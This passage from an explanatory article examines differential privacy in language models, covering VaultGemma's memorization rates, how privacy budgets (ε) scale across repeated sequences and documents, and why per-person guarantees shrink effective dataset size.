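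A random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once, which language models rarely copy anyway. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 10.7% for Llama 3.2, the same size as VaultGemma. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

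This does not contradict Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Text that appears on many web pages reaches the model in many sequences, and Google's data probably contains far more copies than the five counted in the Pile. Much of this text is harmless, such as software licences, but a person's details can be on many pages too. Diwan and colleagues sent 200 prompts to VaultGemma, such as a request for someone's email address, and in two cases the answer matched a real person's published details. They could not confirm that these came from the training data.

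### Which ε counts as strong, and for whom

Published guidance roughly agrees on how to rank values of ε, but the labels differ. Ponomareva and colleagues call values under 1 strong and values under 10 reasonable. McKenna and colleagues describe 1 to 10 as moderate, while Zuo and colleagues label 1, 5 and 10 as high, medium and low protection. These labels mean little unless the developer states what counts as one record.

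VaultGemma shows how much the choice of what counts as one record matters. Its developers packed short documents together and split long ones, and their sampling could put the same document into the training mixture up to seven times. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record, so information spread over k sequences has a budget of kε and a larger δ.

| What an attacker looks for | Sequences | ε | Largest change in probability, e^ε | δ |
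|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 10^-10 |
| A sequence that sampling repeated seven times | 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.00002 |
| A document of 10,000 tokens | about 10 | 20 | 485 million times | 0.008 |

These worst-case limits are higher than an exact calculation from the full privacy curve would give. Even so, the formal protection is negligible for a long document and effectively zero for a person who wrote hundreds of pages.

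Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact". The claim is fair for a random nine-digit number, since at ε = 2 an attacker's chance of guessing it rises from one in a billion to at most about seven in a billion. It is too strong for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a disease, because an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right could in principle reach 88%. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's records together where records can be matched to users.

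A published ε can also be wrong because of the code behind it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that two programs for private image generation, PrivImage and DP-FETA, give noticeably weaker guarantees than stated when trained on the full sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. The calculated upper limit on their privacy loss rises with dataset size, so adding records does not fix the error.

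Guaranteeing privacy for each person rather than each example makes a dataset effectively smaller when people contribute several examples. McKenna and colleagues count a dataset's size in individuals, however many examples each contributes. The 2,000 faces in the study by Chung and colleagues belong to 250 people, so a guarantee for each person would have to work with an n of 250. For a hospital with 10,000 scans of 2,000 patients, the noise would be five times larger relative to the data if the guarantee covered each patient rather than only each scan.
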